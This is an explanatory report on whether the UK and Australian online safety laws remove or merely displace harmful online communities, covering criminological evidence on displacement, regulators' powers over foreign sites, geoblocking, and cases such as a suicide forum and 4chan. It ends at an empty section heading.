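# Do online safety laws displace harmful communities rather than remove them?

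## What is the difference between removing a harmful community and displacing it?

Online safety laws let a national regulator act against websites, forums and apps that host illegal or harmful material. Some targets are whole communities, such as a forum whose members encourage suicide or one whose members trade fake sexual images of real women. Enforcement removes a community if its harmful activity ends and nothing of comparable volume appears elsewhere, and displaces it if the activity moves to another site or takes another form. People who compare enforcement to whack-a-mole predict that nearly everything a regulator stops in one place will start again in another.

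How much good enforcement does depends on whether it removes a harmful community or only displaces it. A woman whose fake nude image circulates on a forum gains little from the forum's closure if its members repost the image on another site the following week. Several small communities with no documented record of illegal harm have also closed or shut out British visitors, citing the duties in UK law, according to *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms* (Bradley, 2025), a brief for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. Losing these communities is easier to defend if harm falls overall than if it only moves. Regulators also have limited staff, and there is less point in pursuing harmful communities site by site if they reliably re-form.

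### The two laws

The UK's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. It covers search engines and services where users post content or interact, including social media, forums, messaging apps and file-sharing sites. Providers must assess and reduce the risk that people will use their service for crime, take down illegal content, and protect children from some legal material, such as pornography and posts that promote suicide. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes the codes of practice and has been able to enforce the illegal-content duties since 17 March 2025. According to the British government's explainer, *Online Safety Act*, the duties can apply to providers abroad, and Ofcom has a taskforce for "small but risky" services, a description that fits a single-purpose forum better than Facebook.

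Australia's Online Safety Act dates from June 2021 and took effect on 23 January 2022, according to the Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner*. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), often starts from an individual complaint. The Australian Government's *Current legislation* describes schemes through which bullied children, abused adults and people whose intimate images are shared without consent can seek the material's removal. eSafety's *Industry regulation* also sets out enforceable codes and standards for whole sectors, including hosting companies, app stores and search engines. On 25 November 2026 Parliament added a "digital duty of care", which requires services to reduce the risk of harm before it occurs and carries fines of up to 5% of global revenue, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported. The amendments also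 let eSafety remove "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images from photographs of real people, and aim to give Australians a right to sue platforms, according to Jacqueline So (2026), in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), delayed the main schedules by 12 months, so Australia's enforcement to date has been under the 2021 Act.

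### Five outcomes

A community under pressure from a regulator can go five ways, and more than one of them can happen at once:

- Closure: the site goes offline everywhere.
- Lasting shrinkage: the site stays up with fewer members or less harmful activity, and does not recover.
- Withdrawal from one country: the operator turns away visitors whose internet addresses appear to be in that country (a geoblock) and goes on serving everyone else.
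- Relocation: the same people resume the same activity on another site or app.
- Replacement: new sites open, or new participants step in, to meet the demand that the old site met.

Removing a harmful community means stopping its harmful activity, which closing its site may not do. A forum can close for good while its members post as often as before somewhere else. A site can also stay open after most of the harmful activity on it has stopped, which would be a better result than many closures.

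Withdrawal from one country is the hardest of the five to judge. In April 2025 the video site BitChute, the social network Gab and the forum Kiwi Farms all announced that they were blocking UK visitors, citing the Online Safety Act. Bradley records that all three stayed online elsewhere. Worldwide activity on such a site may hardly change, but the general purpose in section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* is to make internet services safer "for individuals in the United Kingdom", and Ofcom has no mandate to reduce what Americans write for other Americans. If fewer British teenagers come across a forum's suicide content, the law has partly achieved its purpose, even if the forum's total activity does not fall.

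That defence is stronger when the harm comes from reading the material, as with encouragement to suicide, because keeping readers out prevents the harm. A geoblock protects the victim less when the harm comes from an image's existence. Fewer of her neighbours and colleagues will see the picture, which helps her somewhat, but strangers abroad can still copy it and post it on a site that British visitors can open.

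### Displacement and diffusion in criminology

Police dealt with displacement long before internet regulators did. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, defines it as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, method or type of offence to another because of a prevention effort. These categories apply fairly well to the internet. Members of a forum that has been shut down might move to another one (place), post when no moderator is working (time), switch from celebrities to classmates (target), send images privately instead of publishing them (method), or take up blackmail (offence).

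Some lists also include displacement by offender, in which new people take over from those who quit or were arrested. Guerette calls this replacement, because the original offenders have not moved. Although the distinction matters little to victims, it matters a good deal to regulators, because banning or prosecuting known members can stop relocation but will not stop newcomers.

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, a fall in harm at places or times the intervention did not target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *The Evidence on Displacement*, attributes it to deterrence, because offenders are unsure how far the new risk extends, and to discouragement, because they come to think the reward no longer justifies the effort. The online equivalent would be a forum tightening its rules after seeing Ofcom fine a different forum.

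How often does each occur? Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in a particular setting. Tighter security at cash machines is an example. In 102 of the evaluations the researchers could look for crime moving or for benefits spreading, and these yielded 574 separate checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. A breakdown by type, which covers 572 of the checks, runs as follows:

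| Type of change | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

These figures show how often evaluators saw displacement, not how much crime moved, so the 26% does not mean that a quarter of the crime went elsewhere. There is less evidence on the amount. Guerette and Bowers could compare displacement to other places with the reduction in crime at the target in only 13 studies, where the displacement was smaller on average.

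Activity at a second location does not by itself prove displacement, because it may have been there before the first location was shut down. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, people said that it had moved to another drug market. But the other market was smaller and sold heroin, and none of the former marijuana dealers were working there.

The review has weaknesses as evidence about online displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the underlying studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. The review also left out evaluations of targeted police tactics, which arguably resemble a regulator's pursuit of one forum more closely than a new lock does. Offenders who move to another jurisdiction, or to crimes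 that few people report, can also drop out of the data.

There are also reasons to expect more displacement online than on the street. Displacement is more likely when offenders are highly motivated, know the alternatives and have an opportunity close by. On the street, it becomes less likely as offenders get further from familiar ground. Online, a new forum is no further away than the old one, and Bradley describes terrorist networks that already use several services at once. Casual visitors may be less likely to move. The Center gives the example of an occasional shoplifter, who will not travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. Someone who stumbled on a forum through a search engine may be just as unlikely to look for its successor. In that case, the committed members would move while many casual visitors would not, and the overall result would depend on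 the size of each group.

Bradley makes a stronger claim, that improvements on one platform "invariably result in a deterioration elsewhere". The brief's main recent example is from the messaging service Telegram. After it announced a crackdown on illegal content in September 2024, some white supremacist extremists moved to SimpleX, a smaller, privacy-focused messaging app. This is good evidence that displacement happens, but Bradley does not say how many people moved, stayed or gave up, so it does not show that displacement always happens, let alone that everyone moves.

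### Measuring the share that moves

Settling such disputes takes a number. A simple one is the displacement share:

$$\text{displacement share} = \frac{\text{rise elsewhere above the counterfactual}}{\text{fall at the target}}$$

The displaced share is the rise in harmful activity elsewhere divided by the fall at the target. Both changes are measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. A share of 0% means that no activity moved, and 100% means that all the activity lost at the target moved elsewhere. Above 100%, the intervention increased total activity. A negative share means that activity elsewhere fell too, which is called diffusion of benefits. The net effect is the fall at the target minus the rise elsewhere.

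In a hypothetical case, a forum carries 1,000 posts a week until a regulator acts, and then carries none. Similar sites go from a combined 2,000 posts a week to 2,700, but they were already growing and would have reached 2,200 anyway. The regulator's action therefore moved 500 posts a week to those sites, which makes the displacement share 50% of the forum's 1,000 posts and the net effect a fall of 500 posts a week. An analyst who ignored the existing growth would have reported a share of 70%. The forum's own trend matters too, because a forum that was already shrinking would have lost some of those 1,000 posts without the regulator's action.

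Nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. In *Assessing Displacement*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises police to measure three areas before and after they act: the target, the places where crime might plausibly go, and a similar area that the intervention could not have affected. Researchers who study online communities do much the same with comparable sites, or with a weighted blend of them known as a synthetic control. The choice of destinations matters as much as the choice of comparison. If the destination area is too large, the displaced activity is lost in the ordinary volume. Five hundred extra posts would stand out across a few small forums but not on a platform with millions of users. If the area is too small, the analyst may miss the place where people went.

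The share includes both relocation and replacement. Five hundred new posts might come from old members using new names or from newcomers who never used the closed forum, and researchers can tell them apart only by tracing accounts or surveying users.

### What a count of posts leaves out

A share based on posts treats every post as equally harmful. Changing that assumption can reverse the verdict on the invented forum:

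| Assumption (all figures invented) | At the target before | Elsewhere, above the counterfactual | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post counts the same | 1,000 posts | 500 posts | 50% |
| Each displaced post does three times the harm | 1,000 units of harm | 1,500 units of harm | 150% |
| 200 people read each old post, 20 read each displaced one | 200,000 readings | 10,000 readings | 5% |
| 200 people read each old post, 600 read each displaced one | 200,000 readings | 300,000 readings | 150% |

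The same number of posts moved in all four rows. In the third, the regulator has almost wiped out the forum's audience. In the second and fourth, the public is worse off than before.

Criminologists call displacement benign when the relocated crime does less harm than the original, and malign when it does more. Something like malign displacement followed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when Amazon's cloud business suspended service to Parler, a social network with 12.3 million monthly users. Some of those users moved to Telegram. Bradley reports that administrators of white supremacist channels there traded advice on how to draw the arriving Trump supporters into neo-Nazism. Counting posts before and after the move would not show that these users were now among people trying to recruit them.

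The number of uploads can be a poor guide to how many people see the material. After a white supremacist livestreamed a mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming site Twitch removed the original broadcast. A single copy on another video site, Streamable, then drew more than 3 million views, and Facebook users shared a link to it more than 47,000 times.

Recruitment should be considered separately because groups use different services for different purposes. Bradley cites the researcher Ali Fisher's account of how networks affiliated with Islamic State use large platforms to reach and recruit new people, and smaller services to coordinate and store material. A group removed from a large platform may keep all its existing members active on a small one but attract fewer new ones. Its post count would barely fall at first, though the group might shrink over the years as members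 left. Short studies will miss this decline, and the Center notes that most evaluations of crime prevention follow events for less than two years.

Private channels are the most serious gap in measuring displacement. When members move from a public forum to a closed group or an encrypted app, researchers may see activity fall on the forum but not see it rise elsewhere, so full displacement looks like removal and the regulator appears more successful than it was. A low displacement share based only on public sites is therefore a minimum. However, moving to a private channel does make the group harder to find for people who don't already know it.

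## What can the British and Australian regulators do to a site based abroad?

Both online safety laws apply to operators with no office, staff or server in the country. Enforcing them abroad is much harder than at home, because a regulator cannot seize a foreign server or make a foreign bank pay a fine. Ofcom and eSafety therefore also have powers over some of the companies that connect a site to its visitors. The limits of these powers affect whether a site changes, closes or only withdraws from one country.

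### Which foreign sites the UK Act covers

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* applies only to foreign services that have "links with the United Kingdom", which section 4 defines in three ways. The service may have a significant number of UK users, or the UK may be one of its target markets. A service that meets neither test is still covered if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. A foreign forum with only a handful of British members is therefore covered if its content is dangerous enough.

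In its impact assessment, the UK government estimated that the Online Safety Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, according to *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026). It expected 80% of the 25,000 providers in the UK to have fewer than ten employees. The Act also covers forums run by volunteers.

Providers must repeat their assessment of illegal content at least once a year, looking separately at 17 categories of serious offence. The measures they then take must be proportionate. A provider that adopts all the measures Ofcom's codes recommend for its type of service automatically meets the related duties (Hishon, Rennie and colleagues, 2026, *Online Safety Regulation*), but it may instead choose other measures that work.

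These duties concern a provider's systems more than individual posts. Ofcom is unlikely to act solely because one harmful item has appeared, according to its *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024). It pays more attention if especially harmful material stays up for a long time, or if there is a lot of it.

### From information notice to fine

A case often starts with an information notice, a legal demand for documents such as the site's risk assessment. Ofcom can send one to the operator, a company that serves the site, or anyone else who seems to hold relevant information. Failing to answer is itself a breach, so Ofcom can fine a silent operator without proving anything about the site's content. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) reports 197 notices to businesses with US addresses by 26 February 2026. Ofcom sent none of them through the treaty under which Britain and the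 United States help each other in criminal matters.

Ofcom may investigate a suspected breach. It cannot pursue every one, so it weighs the risk of harm, the wider value of the case and the staff it would need. It can also drop an investigation that is no longer a priority, as it may when a site responds by blocking British visitors.

If Ofcom continues an investigation, its next step is a provisional decision, formally a "provisional notice of contravention". It needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the provider has broken a duty. Ofcom must give its reasons and any fine it proposes, and let the provider reply. If it is then satisfied that there was a breach, it can issue a confirmation decision to fine the provider, order it to take particular steps, or both. Ofcom can ask a civil court to enforce the steps.

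Under section 133 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can only require steps that relate to a service's design or operation in the UK, or as it affects UK users, so it cannot make a foreign forum delete a post for readers everywhere. Enforcement is also slow. Ofcom's first investigation of a service under the Act, into a suicide forum, took 13 months to reach a confirmation decision, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025).

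Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit applies only to companies with more than £180 million in qualifying revenue, so a small forum faces the same £18 million maximum as a medium-sized company. Ofcom sets the amount case by case.

Collecting a fine is harder than imposing one. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom may have to identify the people behind the site and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. In an October 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, headed *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom reported that it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed. Ofcom's early cases mostly involved small overseas services, and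 it expects larger companies to be more likely to pay.

Prosecution rarely solves this problem. Only a narrow set of breaches, including some failures to protect children, can lead to criminal liability. The Act also rules out criminal proceedings once Ofcom has imposed a fine or a court has granted a business disruption order, as Ofcom (2026) explained when it announced its provisional decision on the suicide forum.

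### Orders against other companies

Business disruption measures are court orders against companies other than the operator. A service restriction order makes companies stop supplying or promoting a site. An access restriction order makes companies impede British users' access to it. Each comes in a full and an interim version, under sections 144 to 147 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*:

| Order | Companies it can bind | State of the breach | Further condition |
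|---|---|---|---|
| Service restriction | Payment firms, advertising networks, search engines, social media | Proven and continuing | The order is proportionate to the risk of harm in the UK |
| Interim service restriction | The same | Likely | The risk is too serious to wait for proof |
| Access restriction | Internet providers, app stores | Proven and continuing | Cutting off services has not prevented significant harm, or probably would not |
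| Interim access restriction | The same | Likely | Both of the conditions in the two rows above |

Blocking is meant for cases where cutting off a site's services is not enough. Ofcom can seek a block without first trying to cut off services if it can satisfy the court that cutting them off would probably fail. An obvious example would be a forum that takes no payments and carries no advertising, since it has little income to lose.

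Ofcom can apply for a full order without issuing a decision first if the risk of harm justifies the haste, but it must still prove that a breach has occurred and is continuing. An interim order requires only a likely breach, but according to Ofcom's letter to the Lords committee, showing this takes a similar level of evidence in practice, so the interim route may save little time.

The court must also consider the rights of the provider, the companies that would have to act and the site's British users, and each order must have an expiry date. As far as possible, the order must affect only the service's British users. A payment firm could refuse British customers' payments to a site and still process everyone else's. The Act defines a supporting service as one that "facilitates the provision of the regulated service", which looks broad enough to include hosting, although hosting is not among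 its examples. But withdrawing a server usually takes the whole site offline worldwide, which would be difficult to reconcile with the limit to British users.

### Why an effective geoblock prevents a court order

A foreign operator can avoid most of this by blocking British visitors. Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) notes that some services might geoblock the UK instead of protecting British users, and adds, "That is their choice." The operator must maintain the geoblock consistently and not encourage British users to get round it, for example by linking to a VPN.

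Ofcom accepts geoblocks because the Act protects only people in the UK. If they can no longer use a site, its operator is no longer failing to protect them, however bad the content remains. This also limits when Ofcom can get the court orders, because section 144 requires that "the failure is continuing". Once a site's geoblock works, Ofcom has no continuing breach to show a court, even if the site had broken the law for a year.

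An unpaid fine is not enough to justify a blocking order. Section 144 treats it as an additional ground only if the breach itself continues and the confirmation decision imposed no other steps. An operator can geoblock the UK, ignore the fine and be safe from a blocking order. Ofcom reached this conclusion about the suicide forum in its *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (July 2026). It also found that the Act does not allow a conditional order, which would take effect automatically if a site lifted its geoblock. Ofcom has since asked for changes to these rules.

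Ofcom has not treated VPN access alone as enough to make a service "capable of being used in the United Kingdom", although that test, read literally, might cover any site that a British user can reach through a VPN. In May 2026 Ofcom found that the suicide forum still had links with the UK because registered members could log in from Britain without a VPN. When the operator closed that route, Ofcom concluded that there were no longer legal grounds for a blocking order, although VPN users could still get in.

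There is a good argument for Ofcom's reading. If VPN access were enough to bring a site under British rules, a foreign operator could hardly ever leave the British market, and would have to follow those rules for its entire site or close it. The drawback is that a geoblock is least likely to stop committed members, because they are the most likely to use a VPN.

The rule gives operators a strong reason to withdraw rather than reform, because a geoblock needs only a technical setting, while moderation takes continuing work. A forum that exists to share illegal material could not moderate it properly without losing its purpose. For such a site, British law makes withdrawal from one country the easiest of the five outcomes. Once the operator has withdrawn, Ofcom can no longer threaten it with a court order that might have pushed it to go further.

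### What eSafety can order

Australia's regulator, eSafety, can act against specific content. It often begins by informally asking a service to remove material, which it has found is generally faster than formal action (eSafety, 2026). If the request fails, or if eSafety chooses not to make one, it can issue a removal notice. These notices cover the bullying, abuse and intimate-image cases handled by its complaint schemes, as well as "class 1" material, a legal category for the worst content, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror material.

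Other notices go to companies that help people find the content. A link-deletion notice requires a search engine to stop showing links to it, and an app-removal notice requires an app store to stop offering an app. After violent attacks in Sydney in April 2024, eSafety sent link-deletion notices to search engines to make footage harder to find in Australia (eSafety, 2024). eSafety can issue these notices itself, whereas Ofcom must apply to a court for a business disruption measure to make a search engine drop a site.

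eSafety can also require internet providers to block some material, a power that Hearsay (2025), a legal journal, lists among its main tools. The blocking scheme is for extreme violence, such as footage of a terrorist attack. It does not give eSafety a general power to block any foreign forum that breaks Australian law.

Industry codes and standards are closer to the British duties, since they govern how a service works. The first codes became mandatory in December 2023, and standards for messaging services and a wide range of other websites and apps followed in December 2024, according to eSafety. The codes and standards require companies to act against seriously harmful material before anyone complains. eSafety can direct a company to comply or ask a court to impose civil penalties.

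### The dispute over a worldwide removal

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel in a church in the Sydney suburb of Wakeley, and video of the attack spread online. The next day eSafety sent X Corp, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), a notice covering 65 posts. *Removal notice requiring you to remove class 1 material from your service* (2024) gave the company 24 hours to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the video.

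Meta and Reddit deleted the posts that eSafety identified on their platforms. X instead geoblocked its 65 posts in Australia. eSafety considered this inadequate because Australians with a VPN could still watch the video in about 60 of them, according to eSafety's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. The notice was meant to stop everyone in Australia from accessing the video, and eSafety argued that this required hiding it from users worldwide. X replied that a worldwide restriction went beyond what was reasonable, according to *eSafety showdown*, an account of the case by the law firm HopgoodGanim.

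Australia's Federal Court granted eSafety an interim injunction on 22 April and another two days later, which required X to hide the posts until 10 May, according to eSafety's *Federal Court order* (2024). In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett refused on 13 May to extend the restriction.

Justice Kennett accepted that X could reasonably and lawfully have deleted all 65 posts, as other companies had done. "However, this is not the test," he wrote, as quoted in The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web*. The question was whether the Australian Act required X to delete them. If it did, eSafety would be deciding what people in every other country could see. He thought this would damage relations between nations, and that other countries would probably ignore or disparage such a notice.

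Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment settled. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* interprets it as holding that a geoblock is a reasonable step. A&O Shearman's *Australia cannot censor the global internet* says the court did not decide what "all reasonable steps" means. The second reading is safer, because Justice Kennett was deciding only whether to extend a temporary order, and eSafety dropped the case on 5 June 2024, before any final ruling.

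eSafety's practice has since moved towards Ofcom's. In October 2025 it sent X and Meta removal notices over footage of killings in the United States, and confirmed that a geoblock would be enough to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued removal notices to X and Meta for graphic footage*.

### How far each system reaches

Both regulators can impose legal obligations on a foreign operator, but what they achieve depends on what the operator has to lose. X challenged another eSafety demand, for information about its work against child sexual abuse material. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that the court ruled that X had to answer and ordered it to pay eSafety's costs. X is a known company with a business in Australia to protect, whereas the anonymous owner of a small forum may have no assets there for a court to seize.

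eSafety has the more direct power over content. It can order a service to remove one woman's image, while Ofcom normally has to show that a provider's systems are inadequate. But the notice to X listed particular addresses, and an order of that kind is little use against a forum whose members keep uploading copies elsewhere. The British duties suit that problem better, if the operator can be made to obey them.

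eSafety can act faster than Ofcom through intermediaries because it needs no court's permission to send notices to search engines and app stores. However, its power to order internet blocks covers only some violent material. Ofcom's powers over intermediaries are broader, but it needs a court's approval to use them. It can seek a block on a whole site for any serious continuing breach and try to cut off the site's payments and advertising.

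Neither regulator can reliably protect users who hide their location, or expect to control what people in other countries see. Ofcom has said that neither it nor the British courts can close a website globally. A foreign site will disappear for everyone only if its operator closes it or a company it cannot replace stops serving it.

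## What did the sites pursued by Ofcom do?

Most of the harmful sites whose response to Ofcom is on record blocked British visitors and kept serving everyone else. A few added safeguards, and the American message board 4chan refused to do either. Ofcom has published more about its case against a suicide forum than about most others. The forum's operator took more than ten months to put up a geoblock that Ofcom would accept.

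### The suicide forum

Ofcom opened its investigation on 9 April 2025, about three weeks after the illegal-content duties took effect. It had already asked the operator for the forum's risk assessment in an information notice. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, has linked the forum with more than 130 deaths in the UK, and coroners have cited it in several reports, according to Ofcom (2026). At this stage, the operator made a formal complaint about Ofcom's procedure, which Ofcom answered.

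On 1 July 2025, twelve weeks into the investigation, the operator blocked visitors with UK internet addresses. British visitors then saw a landing page that promoted ways around the block, and the operator removed that message only after Ofcom pursued the matter. In an October update, Ofcom (2025) said the block had made British users less likely to come across illegal material. It put the forum on a watchlist and kept the investigation open.

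The geoblock was incomplete. On 4 November Samaritans, another suicide-prevention charity, gave Ofcom evidence that people in Britain could still open the forum through a mirror site, a copy under a different domain name. Ofcom confirmed that the mirror had accepted visitors from the UK until at least 12.18 pm on 6 November, and found it closed to them the next day (Ofcom, 2025). According to *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026), the operator had blocked British visitors at two of the forum's web addresses but left a third open. Ofcom did not report how long the mirror had been open to British visitors or how many of them had used it.

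Ofcom now made the case a priority. On 6 January 2026 it warned the provider that it would soon issue a provisional decision and was prepared to go to court. It issued the provisional decision in February, gave the provider ten working days to reply, and on 13 May fined it £950,000 for breaches that Ofcom called "serious and deliberate". Investigators had found illegal suicide content on the forum throughout, some of it years old, and the provider had pinned or reposted many of the worst threads.

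Along with the fine, Ofcom gave the provider until 28 May to assess the forum's risks, start moderating illegal content, and give people a way to report it and complain, or to find other measures that met the same duties. Ofcom also said it was preparing to ask a court for business disruption measures. The provider responded by improving its geoblock so that registered users in Britain could no longer log in without a VPN.

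On 20 July 2026 Ofcom announced that it had exhausted every legal route, because a working geoblock ends the breach it would have to prove in court. By then it had made the forum harder to reach from Britain. People without a VPN could no longer open it, except for what Ofcom described as a very small number of registered users who still got in for technical reasons, and major search engines had removed links to it. On the same day Ofcom wrote to internet providers confirming that its net neutrality guidance, which limits how far they may interfere with traffic, does not stop them from adding suicide material to their content filters.

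The forum stayed open to the rest of the world, and to anyone in Britain using a VPN. The US-based provider had not paid its fine by the 12 June deadline.

How much this protects someone depends on how they would reach the forum. A person in distress who types a question into a search engine is now much less likely to find it, and less likely to get in. A long-standing member who already uses a VPN has lost almost no access, and remains in contact with the people whom Suzanne Cater, a director of enforcement at Ofcom, called "predators" in the July statement.

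Bereaved families had campaigned for justice and for better protection of others, and had helped with the investigation. Cater conceded that the outcome might not bring them closure, but argued that it would protect people in the UK in future. Supporters of the Act also complain more broadly that Ofcom's enforcement is a paper tiger. According to Smith, they argue that Ofcom is too averse to risk, interprets the Act too narrowly, lacks strong enough powers, or all three. Ofcom replies that it must consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and let companies answer its findings. Smith thinks this fairly describes what giving such a job to a regulator involves. These requirements may well explain why 13 months passed before the fine, but they do not explain why a charity noticed the mirror site before Ofcom did, when Ofcom had been monitoring the geoblock for four months.

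### Who has paid

By October 2026, Ofcom had collected £135,000 out of more than £7 million in fines. *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, by Hoddinott and Storey for the radio station LBC, had earlier reported about the same rate, with £55,000 received out of more than £3 million imposed on six companies.

Most of the debt is owed by companies that are outside the UK or do not state where they are. In an August answer to a freedom of information request, Ofcom counted £6.1 million in fines on nine such companies up to the end of June. It declined to give payment figures for this group. According to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026), some companies have structured themselves to avoid enforcement, for example by incorporating in places where they have to put very little information on the public register. AVS Group, which runs at least 18 pornography sites,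 owes one of the largest debts. MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026) reported in March that AVS had missed the deadline to pay a £1 million fine for having no age checks. It also owed £50,000 for not answering Ofcom's information requests and £26,000 in daily penalties.

Unpaid fines embarrass Ofcom, but they are a poor measure of whether British users are safer. The suicide forum's provider paid nothing and still shut out most of its British visitors. A profitable company might pay a fine as a cost of doing business and continue to let British visitors in.

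Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, gave evidence about the fined sites to the House of Commons culture committee on 20 October 2026. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account of her evidence from the political website Guido Fawkes. According to that account, nine fines were unpaid, four of the sites had geoblocked the UK, and three were still running unchanged.

This split is useful, but the evidence for it is weak. Guido Fawkes is a partisan site, and its account mentions eleven fines, whereas Ofcom has counted 31 fines on eleven providers. Ofcom's letter to the House of Lords two weeks earlier, *Online Safety Act*, confirms the payment figures but gives no breakdown of how the sites responded. The split of four and three also covers only seven of the eleven providers, and the account leaves open whether the rest complied, closed or did something else. If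 the figures are right, at least three of the eleven fined providers had carried on.

### Sites that withdrew and sites that changed

The fined providers are only part of the record, because Ofcom drops some cases once a site changes or withdraws. By the end of 2025 it had opened investigations into 92 services, according to Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1*, a law firm's review. The table sets out some of the responses on record:

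| Service | Ofcom's main concern | Operator's response | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide forum | Illegal suicide content | Blocked UK visitors | £950,000 |
| Four file-sharing services | Child sexual abuse images | Blocked UK visitors | None |
| Itai Tech's nudify service | No age checks | Blocked UK visitors | Tens of thousands of pounds |
| Pornography site, July 2026 | No age checks | Blocked UK visitors | £630,000 |
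| Pornography site, September 2026 | No age checks | Added age checks | £730,000 |
| Two other file-sharing services | Child sexual abuse images | Added automatic detection | None |
| 4chan | No age checks or risk assessment | Refused | £546,000, with daily penalties |

Seven of these eleven services withdrew from one country, three added safeguards and one refused. These proportions are not representative of online services in general, because Ofcom began with what Linklaters calls "low-hanging fruit", meaning platforms it suspected of doing little or nothing to comply. Companies that met their duties without prompting would not appear in the list.

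None of the harmful services in the table closed worldwide. The closures Linklaters mentions are of hobby forums, one for London cyclists and another for hamster owners, whose operators chose to close them rather than try to comply. A volunteer in Britain may close a harmless forum to be safe because a court can reach their home and savings, whereas the foreign owner of a harmful forum can block British users and keep it open elsewhere.

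The file-sharing cases allow the closest comparison, because Ofcom pursued similar services over the same problem: offenders using them to distribute child sexual abuse images in bulk. Two of the companies adopted perceptual hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known abuse images. It can recognise a slightly altered copy of a known image, but not a new image. Four other services blocked access from the UK instead, and Ofcom closed their cases. Ofcom was still pursuing two more services in October 2025.

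The two services that stayed in Britain and adopted hash-matching probably did more for the children in the pictures than the four that geoblocked British users. A geoblock leaves every file on the server for viewers outside Britain. Hash-matching removes known images from the service, so if the two companies scan uploads from all countries, people abroad lose access too. Offenders may then move the same files to a host that does not scan, and Ofcom did not report whether they did.

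The gap is much narrower for pornography. In July, Ofcom (2026) fined a provider that had already geoblocked the UK. Two months later, Ofcom (2026) fined another that had added age checks. The rule is meant to keep children out, and a geoblock does that at least as well as an age check, although it also turns away adults. The gain from the geoblock shrinks if those adults, or the children, switch to a site with no age checks, and neither announcement included any evidence on whether they do.

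The nudify case is an odd fit for the law Ofcom used. Ofcom fined Itai Tech for lacking age checks and not answering an information notice, rather than for what its service did to the women in the photographs. The geoblock makes it harder for a schoolboy in Leeds to use the service on a picture of a classmate, though he can look for another that still accepts British users. It does not stop someone abroad from using the service on a picture of a British woman.

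Ofcom fairly clearly caused the geoblocks. An operator that was losing money or interest would close its site or let it decay, and would have no reason to block visitors from only one country. The timing also fits, since the suicide forum, the file-sharing services and the pornography site all acted after Ofcom began to pursue them. The new safeguards are harder to attribute to Ofcom, because companies also adopt age checks and image detection under pressure from other governments. But both file-sharing companies adopted a measure that Ofcom's codes recommend after Ofcom had raised concerns with them.

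### 4chan's refusal

4chan is an American image board whose users mostly post anonymously. Ofcom decided that the Act covered it partly because of the site's own claims about its audience. 4chan had advertised more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7% of them British, according to extracts that the American magazine Reason published from a court judgment. That would be about 1.4 million people, the site's largest audience outside the United States.

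On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its risk assessment, and later asked for its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither. It argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, shielded it from such demands, and that Ofcom had not delivered its notices properly. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day until the daily penalties reached £6,000. 4chan's lawyer posted that the site would obey British censorship laws "when pigs fly", as the law firm Wiggin recorded.

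In March 2026, Ofcom imposed much larger fines on 4chan: £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 over its illegal-content risk assessment and £20,000 over its terms of service, according to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. The fines total £520,000, or £546,000 with the earlier penalties.

In August 2025, 4chan sued Ofcom in a Washington court together with the company behind Kiwi Farms, the forum that had announced a UK geoblock that April. Both companies said they had no presence or equipment outside the United States, and they wanted the court to stop Ofcom from applying British law to them.

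### What the American court decided

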